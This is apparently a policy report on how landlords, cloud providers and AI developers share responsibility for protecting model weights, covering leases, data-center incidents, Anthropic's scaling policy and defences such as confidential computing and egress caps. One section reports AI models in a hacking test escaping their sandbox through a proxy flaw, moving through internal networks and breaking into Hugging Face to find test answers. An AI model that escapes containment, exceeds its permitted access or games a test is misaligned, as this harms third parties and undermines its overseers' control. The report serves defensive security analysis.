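A tenant's landlord may change during the lease. Equinix can transfer an order to another company by giving notice, but a customer needs Equinix's consent to transfer its own. CoreWeave negotiated more protection as a tenant. Its landlord generally can't sell the building to a CoreWeave competitor or a sanctioned party, and a buyer must have, or hire, an operator with similar experience. The buyer must also be able to meet the landlord's obligations under the lease, including those in the unpublished security schedule.

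These protections have limits. The lease's list of competitors covers those named in CoreWeave's securities filings and a limited number of others. If a company isn't on the list when it starts to negotiate, CoreWeave can't always block the sale by adding it later. The restriction also doesn't cover pledging the lease to lenders, and the property already has a mortgage arranged through Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation. If a lender forecloses, CoreWeave can stay but must accept the new owner as its landlord, subject to a separate agreement with the lender. The form of that agreement isn't public, so it's unclear whether a competitor could buy the building in a foreclosure sale.

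The tenant can change as well. Cipher leased a data center in Colorado City, Texas, to Fluidstack in September 2025, and Google signed the accompanying *Recognition Agreement* (2025). If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or fails to pay its rent, Google and Cipher have 90 days to agree on a new tenant. If they don't, Google generally has to take over the lease, although after six years, or if little equipment is installed, it can pay a fee to end the lease. Google would then offer Fluidstack's "strategic" customers up to twelve months to keep using the space. Those customers would have to follow Google's security policies and let Google staff be present when they visit. A developer that chose Fluidstack to avoid relying on a competitor could therefore end up in a hall that a competitor controls.

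Bishop and Kuschel advise tenants to secure, before signing a lease, the right to replace the building's operator, because that right can be expensive to obtain later. Their advice mainly concerns poor maintenance, but the same right would help a tenant remove an operator whose guards or technicians had become a security risk.

### Leaving the building

When a contract ends, the tenant has to remove its equipment. Under Equinix's federal terms, equipment counts as abandoned, and Equinix can sell it, if the customer hasn't removed it or given instructions within ten days, or thirty if the contract ended because of Equinix's breach. In the CoreWeave lease, the landlord can dispose of leftover property thirty days after a written notice. The removal clauses in both contracts, and in STACK's policies, cover matters such as cost and repairs but not erasing disks. *Activating the Colo Model*, from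 Bishop and Kuschel's firm, Morgan Lewis, recommends that agreements set requirements for destroying data.

A tenant can also lose access before the contract ends. An optional clause in Equinix's federal terms lets the company bar customers with overdue bills from entering the site or removing equipment until they pay. If a neocloud fell behind on its bills under such a clause, disks holding a developer's weights could be locked in a building the developer couldn't enter. CoreWeave's landlord has waived any lien on the tenant's property, so it can't claim the servers as security for unpaid rent. Encryption helps whether a landlord locks a tenant out or claims its servers, as long as the developer keeps the keys elsewhere.

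### What the landlord pays for

Landlords compensate tenants for downtime by formula. Under Equinix's federal terms, a customer with two power circuits to a cabinet can claim a service credit if both are down at once for a total of 26 seconds or more in a month. The credit is one-thirtieth of the monthly power charge for the affected cabinets, plus another thirtieth for each additional full hour. A customer that pays $30,000 a month to power ten cabinets would get $4,000 back if they all lost power for a little over three hours. Credits are the only remedy for missed service levels, and they can't exceed the monthly charge for the space or service.

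Equinix's service levels cover power, climate and cross-connects. None covers guards or doors, so a customer gets no credit if an intruder enters its cage. The customer could try to sue for breach of contract, but the terms exclude indirect losses, lost profits and lost business. These make up most of the cost of a stolen model, because the developer still has its own copy of the weights and the servers still work. If the thief was a technician on a Smart Hands visit, the terms cap Equinix's liability at the fee for that visit, unless the law forbids this.

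CoreWeave's lease also excludes lost profits for both sides and caps the landlord's total liability at an amount that Applied Digital redacted. Some claims fall outside the cap, but the filing doesn't show which. The landlord has obligations only to CoreWeave, so a developer whose weights were stolen through the landlord's carelessness would have to claim against CoreWeave under the developer's own contract with it, and CoreWeave couldn't recover lost profits from the landlord. Google got more protection in the Recognition Agreement, which lets it rely directly on Cipher's duties if its equipment is lost or damaged in the hall. A developer could ask for a similar right, but that right would need to cover copied data as well as hardware.

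Pillsbury's *Five Legal Provisions to Negotiate in a Colocation Agreement*, a law firm's guide, warns that if a contract excludes the most likely harms, the remedy "may be much narrower than the operational risk". It suggests negotiating whether data security should have its own liability cap. Landlords have reasons to resist a high one. A power failure has a clear beginning and end and a known cost, while a theft of model weights may be discovered months later, with no agreement on how the thief got in or what the model was worth. The loss could also be many times the rent. Equinix's federal terms require the company to carry $5 million of professional and cyber insurance per claim, far less than the cost of a frontier model. A higher cap would give landlords more reason to spend money on security, but would probably still fall far short of the loss.

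### What one neocloud asks of its hosts

SF Compute, which sells computing time on AI chips, publishes its standards for the colocation sites that host its machines in *Colo Requirements* (2026). This version took effect on July 7, 2026, and contracts cite it specifically. "Core" requirements are mandatory, while "nice-to-have" requirements count toward a site's score, but SF Compute may accept an unmet "nice-to-have" requirement in return for a promise to fix it.

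| Requirement | Tier |
|---|---|
| Measures against unauthorized entry to the hall and access to hardware | Core |
| Badge readers, a mantrap or vestibule, and visitor logs | Core |
| Physical or virtual inspection on request | Core |
| SOC 2 Type II, PCI DSS and ISO 27001 certification | Core |
| No restrictions or metering on network traffic | Core |
| Perimeter fence | Nice-to-have |
| Dedicated single-tenant cage | Nice-to-have |

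A mantrap is a small entry room with two doors that don't open at the same time. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover a company's general security controls, while PCI DSS is the payment-card standard. These certificates show that an outsider has examined the operator, although a SOC 2 report can leave out work done by the operator's suppliers. SF Compute's inspection right is much stronger than Transport for London's because it isn't limited to one visit a year.

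Without its own cage, SF Compute's equipment could be in a hall where other customers and their visitors walk past it. Cabinet doors would then matter more, but the requirements don't include cabinet locks. Staff must be on duty around the clock, but they can work on site or at a network operations center, so a site may have nobody in the building at night. By contrast, BCLP reports that agreements with AI tenants now specify anti-climb fences, vehicle barriers and biometric checks. BCLP advises on such deals and is probably describing the more demanding ones.

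SF Compute's standard cluster is 1,024 GPUs in about two megawatts of space, which is far too small to train a frontier model but large enough to run one. Its requirements for sites don't set a deadline for reporting a break-in, rules for vetting the landlord's staff or conditions on a change of owner, though individual contracts may add them. A site that misses a core requirement can still sign a lease if it commits to meeting the standard within a set period, such as 60 days. It is unclear whether machines can be installed before then.

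The network rule makes sense commercially because customers move large datasets and don't want the landlord to slow them down or charge by volume. But the site also needs two 100-gigabit connections, which could carry a model's weights out quickly, and without metering, an unusual transfer wouldn't show up on a bill from the landlord. Under the rule, SF Compute or its customer can still limit outgoing traffic on their own equipment, but the requirements don't assign that job to anyone.

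## Where have duties fallen between the parties?

As of December 2026, no one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights through a company that hosted them. Two well-known leaks of other models came from people who had received copies legitimately. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral blamed the leak of an older model on an employee of a customer with early access.

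This is only weak evidence that hosts are safe. A developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights, and companies often keep security incidents confidential. Most of what is known about gaps between the parties therefore comes from outages, thefts of other kinds of data, and flaws that researchers found before any known attacker used them. Outages are probably overrepresented because customers notice them at once.

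### Landlord and tenant

On October 15, 2022, lithium-ion batteries caught fire on the third basement level of a data center that SK C&C ran in Pangyo, near Seoul. Its tenants included Kakao, whose messaging app 90 percent of South Koreans use, and the internet company Naver.

Most of the government's findings, reported in Choi and Cha's *Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries*, concern the building. The battery monitoring system showed normal temperatures until just before the fire. Some of the backup power units stopped working because they were too close to the batteries. The gas extinguishers had little effect on burning lithium-ion cells, and the site had to shut off its electricity so that firefighters could spray water safely. SK C&C had a fire manual, but no detailed plan or drills for a real fire.

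Only SK C&C could have prevented the fire, but its tenants could limit the damage. Naver had duplicated its services across data centers and restored most of them within 12 hours. Kakao needed 127 hours and 33 minutes, mainly because it hadn't properly duplicated the tools its engineers use to run its services. In its own review, Kakao blamed the lack of redundancy and the lack of a central team to manage the crisis, according to Lee (2022).

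Kakao and SK each had grounds to blame the other. Data Center Dynamics reported that Kakao blamed SK's batteries, and later that the ministry singled out Kakao for criticism. Users filed 105,116 damage claims over the Kakao outage. Of these, 13,198 described financial losses from free services, and an official said there was no legal basis to require compensation for those losses. Kang (2022) reported that one of Kakao's two chief executives resigned.

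The government gave each company its own list of improvements:

| Company | Role | Requested improvements |
|---|---|---|
| SK C&C | Data-center operator | Detect fires by more than battery sensors; separate batteries from other electrical equipment; be able to cut power to one area without entering it; plan and train for disasters |
| Kakao | Tenant | Duplicate operating tools and key functions such as login across data centers; run drills; notify users quickly; set principles for compensation |
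| Naver | Tenant | Review recovery targets; rehearse the complete loss of its main data center |

According to Cha's *Lee Jong-ho*, the science minister also backed a "Kakao Outage Recurrence Prevention Act". In December 2022 the National Assembly amended several laws to bring large data centers and large online services into the disaster-management system that already covered telecom carriers. The operator and the major tenant now each have duties to the government, whatever their lease says. The Korean rules are a useful precedent for licensing, although they are mainly about keeping services running.

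The main lesson for tenants is to keep a working copy somewhere else, but this is harder to apply to model weights because each extra site is another place they could be stolen from.

The failure at CME Group involved a longer chain of companies. CME, which runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, sold its data center in Aurora, Illinois, to CyrusOne in 2016 and leased it back for 15 years. On the night of November 27, 2025, the building overheated and trading on CME's markets stopped for more than ten hours.

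CyrusOne blamed the CME data center outage on human error, saying onsite staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and led several chillers to fail.

Carrier Management (2025) reported that CyrusOne had outsourced facility operations at roughly 50 North American data centers to the property-services company Jones Lang LaSalle (JLL). Some potential tenants went elsewhere, partly because they wanted more of the landlord's own employees on site. Rivals such as QTS, which houses SpaceX's chips in Atlanta, keep this work in-house. Public accounts of the outage don't establish whether the people who made the mistakes worked for CyrusOne, JLL or another contractor.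 A regulator that licensed only the owner would have to trace the same chain of contractors after an incident.

CME could have reduced the damage by moving to its backup data center near New York. CyrusOne first told clients about problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), more than sixteen hours before CME emailed its announcement of the halt at 9:41 p.m. Eastern (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). But CME's information suggested a short outage, so it stayed in Aurora. A rule requiring prompt notice would not have been enough, because CME also needed to know the true state of the cooling system. An AI developer whose landlord reports a break-in would have a similar problem. It would probably have to decide whether to shut down its servers before anyone knew what the intruder had touched.

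The outage also harmed firms outside the lease. Clearing firms, which guarantee their clients' trades, had to turn clients away, according to Clancy (2025), in *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients*. Any compensation that CyrusOne paid CME isn't public. The outage also led Goldman Sachs to pause a planned $1.3 billion sale of CyrusOne's mortgage bonds.

CyrusOne added backup cooling within days of the outage, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025), and then changed its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and increased training. Investors and tenants could see the failure and press for these changes, whereas a quiet theft would put much less pressure on a landlord.

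### What a landlord knows about its tenants

A later incident at CyrusOne, whose customers include Microsoft and Meta, is more relevant to protecting model weights. In August 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters demanded $13 million from the company and threatened to publish its files. The group claimed to have floor plans, electrical diagrams, badge audits, inventories of physical keys and contracts with tenants, according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider*.

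CyrusOne had not commented when TechRadar published its article on August 26. The group later released data that allegedly came from the company, according to *CyrusOne Data Breach*, an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a site that tracks leaked personal data. The entry describes the data as mostly business contact details, along with support tickets and other operational information. It doesn't mention floor plans or key records, so the most alarming part of the claim remains unproven.

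If the claim is true, a thief could learn which customers are in which building and how the keys are assigned without breaking into a tenant's network. The tenants couldn't have prevented this, because the files were in the landlord's office systems. Tenants can quickly change their own passwords, but they depend on the landlord to replace the building's locks, and the building's layout is hard for anyone to change.

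Leases and security certificates mostly cover the data hall and its doors. A developer worried about capable attackers would also want to know where the landlord stores drawings and access logs, who can read them, and how soon it would learn of a leak.

### Provider and customer

The 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank that kept much of its data on AWS, is the standard example of a failure on the customer's side. The intruder was a former AWS employee, but she got in through a badly configured firewall that the bank ran on its rented machines. She used it to request temporary credentials from AWS's metadata service, an internal address that issues them to rented machines. Those credentials let her copy the bank's stored files, which held data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

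The intrusion took place in March 2019, but Capital One didn't learn of it until July, when an outsider emailed to say that the bank's data seemed to be on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The download would have looked to AWS's systems like a customer reading its own files with valid credentials. An AI developer that stores copies of its model in the cloud faces the same risk, and its provider may have no reason to treat such a download as suspicious.

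Capital One bore the legal cost. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large American banks, fined it $80 million in August 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the public cloud. The bank also paid $190 million to settle customers' claims. Regulators did not fine AWS, which said its infrastructure had worked as designed.

That outcome follows from the shared-responsibility model, but AWS could also have made the attack harder. In November 2019 it introduced a version of the metadata service that requires a session token, which blocks most attacks of this type. The old version remained available, so customers had to make the switch themselves. The clear division of duties allowed the regulator to fine the bank, but AWS had little legal reason to build in the safer design earlier.

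In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw that customers could do very little about. Many GPU clouds run customers' programs in containers, packages that share the host machine's operating system. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives those programs access to the GPUs. Wiz found that one of the toolkit's setup steps ran with full privileges on the host but accepted a setting from the customer's container. With a three-line build file, a malicious customer could make the host load their code and take over the machine.

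The attacker could then read or change other customers' data and models on a shared server. Nvidia had to fix the toolkit, and each cloud provider that ran it had to install the update. The other customers could only ask whether the provider had done so, or pay for their own machines. Wiz advised providers not to rely on containers as the only barrier between customers. Wiz described no actual victims, so the main burden was the work of updating.

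In this case, the provider relied on a supplier to meet its responsibility, which the two-party model doesn't show. A provider can be responsible for separating tenants while depending on Nvidia for the software that does it. A frontier developer with exclusive use of whole servers avoids this flaw but can still inherit problems from the servers' previous user.

### One customer and the next

In 2019 the firmware-security company Eclypsium tested what happens to a bare-metal server after a customer returns it. Its researchers rented one from IBM's cloud and made a harmless change to the firmware of the baseboard management controller, the small computer that can restart and reinstall the server. They also added a user account to the controller. They then returned the server and rented machines until they got the same one again, which they identified by its serial number.

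IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. An attacker could have used the same method to plant a back door and wait for the next customer. That customer might reinstall the operating system, check its own software and encrypt its disks, and still be running on a machine the attacker controlled.

Only IBM could have closed this gap, since the first customer had left and the second had no record of the server's past. IBM rated the problem low severity but said it would reinstall the controllers' firmware, clear their logs and change their passwords before giving a server to another customer. Eclypsium considered the problem much more serious. The test caused no known losses, and it covered only one provider's process at one time.

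*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) warns that firmware attacks become feasible when an attacker gets full access to a server through a bare-metal service. Such an attack threatens the next customer to use the server. The paper also warns that if a provider doesn't clear a GPU's memory properly after a job, the next tenant may find remnants of the previous customer's sensitive data.

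A developer therefore needs a promise that someone will restore the server's firmware to a known version before the developer installs its weights, and will clear the memory and disks after it leaves. A regulator could require the provider to keep a record of both steps for every server.

### Strikes that no tenant could stop

In March 2026 drones reportedly struck AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another site in Bahrain. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that a drone attack also hit a data center of the internet company Yandex in Vladimir.

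Air defense belongs to governments, and no lease or shared-responsibility page gives a tenant the means to stop a drone. A cloud provider can choose safer locations, strengthen buildings and spread its services over several sites. A customer can keep copies elsewhere and decide which countries to use. If a developer puts its most valuable model in a region at risk of war, no other party in the chain can undo that security decision.

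A strike or a large fire can also create an opportunity for theft. Firefighters, engineers and contractors have to enter in a hurry, doors may not lock, and workers may carry out damaged disks with the debris. There is no public evidence that anyone stole data this way after the strikes. Still, an emergency plan should name the party that guards the halls and accounts for the disks when the usual access system stops working. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* suggests that such emergencies may be growing more common, although some of the increase presumably comes from there being more data centers.

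### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, an AI developer's own models were the source of an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

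Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible for the break-in. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through a proxy. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

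Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company had already begun to contain it when OpenAI made contact. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity on its side, and it doesn't mention a warning from any company that hosted the test environment. This doesn't prove that a host missed an obvious signal, because the proxy and the research network were OpenAI's responsibility and the traffic may have looked ordinary to the host.

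The models also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay the attack and another to store data, and only read from the other two. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, says the models reached customer environments on other AI infrastructure services. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of these services directly, which suggests some may not have known about the access. It found no evidence that the providers as a whole were compromised.

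Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists because of a test it had no part in. When it tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters rejected the data, as Fortune (2026) also reported, so Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines. Organizations whose incident plans rely on an outside AI provider should therefore settle in advance whether that provider will allow such work.

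OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting slower research, and deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It had just described another case, in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic has also disclosed incidents. Agents from the two companies hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and European investigations could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls these cases the first test of how the EU will enforce its AI rules.

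OpenAI doesn't report that its models tried to copy any weights. But a route that lets an agent out can also let files out, and a developer that misses the flaw in its own network has no second barrier unless the cloud provider supplies one. The provider could do this by limiting which outside addresses a test cluster can reach, or how much data it can send. Providers normally leave such choices to the customer, so someone would have to ask for these limits.

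### Standards with the same gap

The documents meant to guide security at these sites divide the subject but leave some of the boundaries uncovered. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2026 as SP 800-239, covers the computing environment (access, management, computation and data storage). It leaves the site perimeter, the building, operational technology, the supply chain and personnel to a "correlative initiative".

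The Nvidia flaw and IBM's leftover firmware fall within the draft's scope, but the Pangyo fire, the cooling failure in Aurora and the alleged theft of CyrusOne's building records do not. NIST knows that the areas outside the draft matter too. The program of its July workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, included operational technology, facility construction, and physical and personnel security.

Different specialists can reasonably write separate guidance on servers and chillers, but some situations involve both, as when a cooling technician works among the racks or the building controls share a network with the servers. If each group assumes that the other has covered these situations, an operator could follow both sets of guidance and still miss them.

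The draft describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" between companies, in which tenants want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to protect the data center from malicious tenants. The three parties don't include a separate landlord, so at Abilene the operator's role would cover both Oracle and whoever runs the building.

The law firm Wiley Rein reads the draft as making security in shared data centers a joint responsibility while putting more weight on operators' duties. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the firm also notes that NIST's voluntary guidance often ends up in government contracts. If that happens before the companion work is ready, cloud providers could have detailed obligations for their servers while their landlords have none as detailed.

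*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, does not address how duties are divided. It compares widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models, and assumes that the site has one owner and one tenant. It leaves other ownership models, and data centers that serve models to customers, for later work. This assumption keeps the analysis manageable, but few of the largest sites now fit it. Even Colossus 2, which SpaceX owns and operates, has Anthropic as a tenant.

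The review finds that the standards it examines don't adequately protect checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that engineers save so they can restart training after a failure. It also warns that an intruder in the management plane could spread across a whole cluster, and recommends treating that network as one of the most sensitive on the site.

On a rented cluster, these recommendations would apply to different companies. The developer decides who can read the checkpoints, while the provider usually holds the management controllers that could expose those checkpoints. The review also calls for response plans specific to weight theft. With several companies on site, such a plan would have to specify who can disconnect the cluster, who preserves the access logs and camera footage, and who tells the developer.

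## Can a developer protect its weights from the companies that host them?

Most of the known failures came from accidents, careless configuration or outsiders. A host whose own staff or managers want the weights is harder to plan for. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its Claude models, as Amazon and Google already did. On the same day Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had promised more protection than it could deliver. He reasoned that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies whose machines run them.

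### A promise about "corporate espionage teams"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for deciding which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. In May 2025 the company put a stricter tier, called ASL-3, into effect for Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed the attackers it had in mind:

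| Attacker | Covered by the promise? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organizations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it for a limited time | No |
| Insiders working for a state | No |
| State programs that target Anthropic specifically | No |
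| About ten other groups with state-level resources | No |

Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then extended the exclusion to all insiders with access. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) calls this change a minor revision.

Anthropic had promised to protect Claude's weights from corporate espionage teams but not from insiders, and its security standard didn't specify whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. If they do, the promise excludes the people best placed to steal the weights. Otherwise, it covers a team at Google that set out to copy them.

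Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Claude is available in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, he argued, the team carrying it out could enter the data halls freely and alter the access logs. Anthropic was unlikely to have cameras there and would struggle to verify any logs it received. Habryka concluded that the company was probably breaking its own policy, though he didn't consider the choice especially reckless.

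Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, with no exceptions for clouds. He declined to discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether that meant no host could extract the weights, even with its executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered by email that the May 14 change had dealt with the concern. The two answers are compatible because Anthropic can hold its hosts to the ASL-3 standard while treating a theft ordered by a host's executives as outside that standard.

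Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, defended the exclusion at more length. He cited the US cybersecurity agency's definition of insider threats, which he thought supported a broad reading of "insider". He wrote that any company finds it hard to defend against people with authorized access, and that companies have their own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. He was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and doubted that large technology companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. He accepted that his reading might be unusual and said he would push for clearer wording.

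They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition included 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others who had read the policy expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's staff would outnumber the outsiders, because he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". A data-center manager can have that access without permission to read the weights.

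Karnofsky then said he had meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy was worded differently. On this reading, Anthropic promised to withstand attacks by a host's technician who can open a server but isn't authorized to read the model. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was keeping this promise, though the judgment wasn't his and he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought this unlikely. They were left disagreeing about how secure the hosts were, which outsiders can't check.

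Habryka thought a host was unlikely to steal a developer's weights. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that stealing from a customer would be a felony and would permanently damage the company. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain.

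An order from a host's executives is probably not the most likely route to the weights. Another participant in the discussion noted that criminals commonly hack an insider and use that person's access. They can do the same to a host's technicians without anyone's approval. A policy that covers outside criminals but excludes insiders with access therefore leaves it unclear whether it covers a criminal group that takes over a technician's account.

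Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company requires its partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including role-based access, audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insider threats, and approval before anyone gets access. The list doesn't include physical security of the data halls. The report covers office break-ins and pressure on employees under physical attacks, and attacks on cloud providers under the supply chain. It doesn't explain how Anthropic checks that partners do what they promise.

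### How later versions treat the hosts' staff

Karnofsky led the work on the policy's next major version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, removed the disputed passage instead of clarifying it. It no longer lists the attackers that Anthropic must withstand or defines types of insider. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, so the question about hosts remains open for those protections.

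The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger security needed to resist many state attackers is now only a recommendation to the industry. Clinton had said that Anthropic would eventually treat cloud environments differently under ASL-4, the next tier, but the policy no longer includes that tier.

For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to restrain the developer's "employees and contractors", including its chief executive. A cloud provider might count as a contractor, but a technician from a cooling company hired by the data center's owner probably wouldn't. Version 3.4 of the recommendations, which took effect in July 2026, keeps this wording.

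Under another recommendation in both versions, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights", which would relax protection against some hosts. Google and SpaceX both develop their own models and rent computing to Anthropic, so Anthropic could worry less about them as rivals under such a regime. But the regime wouldn't stop one of their employees from selling the weights to someone outside it.

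Under Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, may be able to influence hosting terms because the officer must review major contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic gives deployment partnerships as an example, which would cover an arrangement like Bedrock. It is less clear whether the officer also reviews leases for chips or buildings.

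### Running a model on a machine the operator can't read

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model is running, by making the chip, and not the server around it, the only place where they are readable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, set out what the chips would have to do. A full sequence would work like this:

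1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the host, and keeps the key on its own systems. The host's disks hold only the encrypted file.
2. When the chip starts, it records a digital fingerprint of its firmware and settings. It signs this record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The signed record is called an attestation.
3. The developer's key server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved version. Only then does it release the key, encrypted so that no other machine can use it.
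4. The chip blocks the rest of the server from the part of its memory that it is about to use. It then decrypts the weights and calculates with them.
5. The chip encrypts whatever it sends out, including data for neighboring chips, before it lets the server read that memory again.

If all this works, an administrator who copies the disk gets an unusable file, and one who logs in to the running server can't read the chip's memory. If a hostile technician or a previous customer has altered the firmware, its fingerprint will be wrong and the key will never arrive. Attestation would also catch much of what Eclypsium found on IBM's returned servers, if it covers the management controller as well as the chip.

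Because the developer holds the key, it can also delete the key when it leaves, which makes any copies left on the host's disks unusable even if the host doesn't wipe them.

The host can still switch the machines off, refuse to repair them, or watch how much power and network traffic the job uses. Commercial designs are not built to resist physical attacks, so the developer depends on the guards, locks and escorts that the host and landlord supply.

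Today's chips also fall short of the full sequence. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, the barrier around the memory depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, although the accelerator should enforce it alone. They also warn that an attacker could combine approved operations to leak data. Firmware could check the order of operations, or the chip could be restricted to larger programs verified as a whole, but neither is standard on current chips.

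Some people think that well-run clouds already keep their operators from reading customers' data. In the thread where Clinton replied, another commenter argued that standing next to a server does not give someone access to what it processes, and cited Nitro, the hardware and software underneath Amazon's rented machines. AWS says that none of its staff, whatever their privileges, can read customers' data on Nitro. The security company NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

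Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating it. He cited Anthropic's 2025 paper on confidential inference, which he said sets out what data centers would need before they could promise security against physical intrusion. He wrote that most of those measures aren't standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts hadn't adopted them all. The paper is weak evidence about the hosts, because a company can recommend a design without revealing how far its suppliers have adopted it. The two sides were also talking about different attacks. Nitro restricts what operators can do through their own systems, while Habryka was worried about people inside the building with time, tools and unrestricted access to the hardware.

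Confidential computing moves some of the developer's trust to the chip's manufacturer, whose built-in keys make the attestation believable. To forge an attestation for Nvidia chips in its own cluster, Oracle would need help from Nvidia or from someone who had stolen Nvidia's keys. Google designs its own TPUs, so a developer that rents them in Google's cloud relies on one company for both the machine and the proof that it is sound. A developer also relies more on the host if the key server runs in the host's cloud, because the host's administrators may be able to get the keys that decrypt the weights.

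### Slowing the way out

Egress limits cap how much data can leave the protected zone, which slows a thief who has got past the other protections. Anthropic introduced preliminary egress limits with ASL-3 and described them as more experimental than its other controls. It hopes eventually to set them so low that its security team would very probably notice a theft before it was complete, even if the attacker had broken into its systems in other ways.

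Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. Two 100-gigabit lines, the minimum that SF Compute asks of its sites, carry 200 billion bits a second, so they could transfer the file out in 80 seconds. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 200 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |
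| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |

No security team could react in 80 seconds, but one has a good chance of reacting in 18 days if someone is watching the traffic, which is necessary because the cap doesn't detect anything by itself.

If the cap applies to each server separately, a thief who controls ten servers can send a tenth of the file from each and finish in less than two days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would cut the transfer time from 18.5 days to 4.6. The cap should therefore apply to the whole zone and leave a wide margin.

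A cap on outbound traffic has to leave room for ordinary work. A token, the fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step, takes up about four bytes as English text. A site that sent its customers ten million tokens a second would need about 320 megabits a second for the text alone, and a thief with that much bandwidth could copy out a 2-terabyte model in about 14 hours. Somebody might notice, because the thief would have to crowd out the customers' answers or hide the weights among them. Still, a tight cap suits a research cluster better than one that serves the public.

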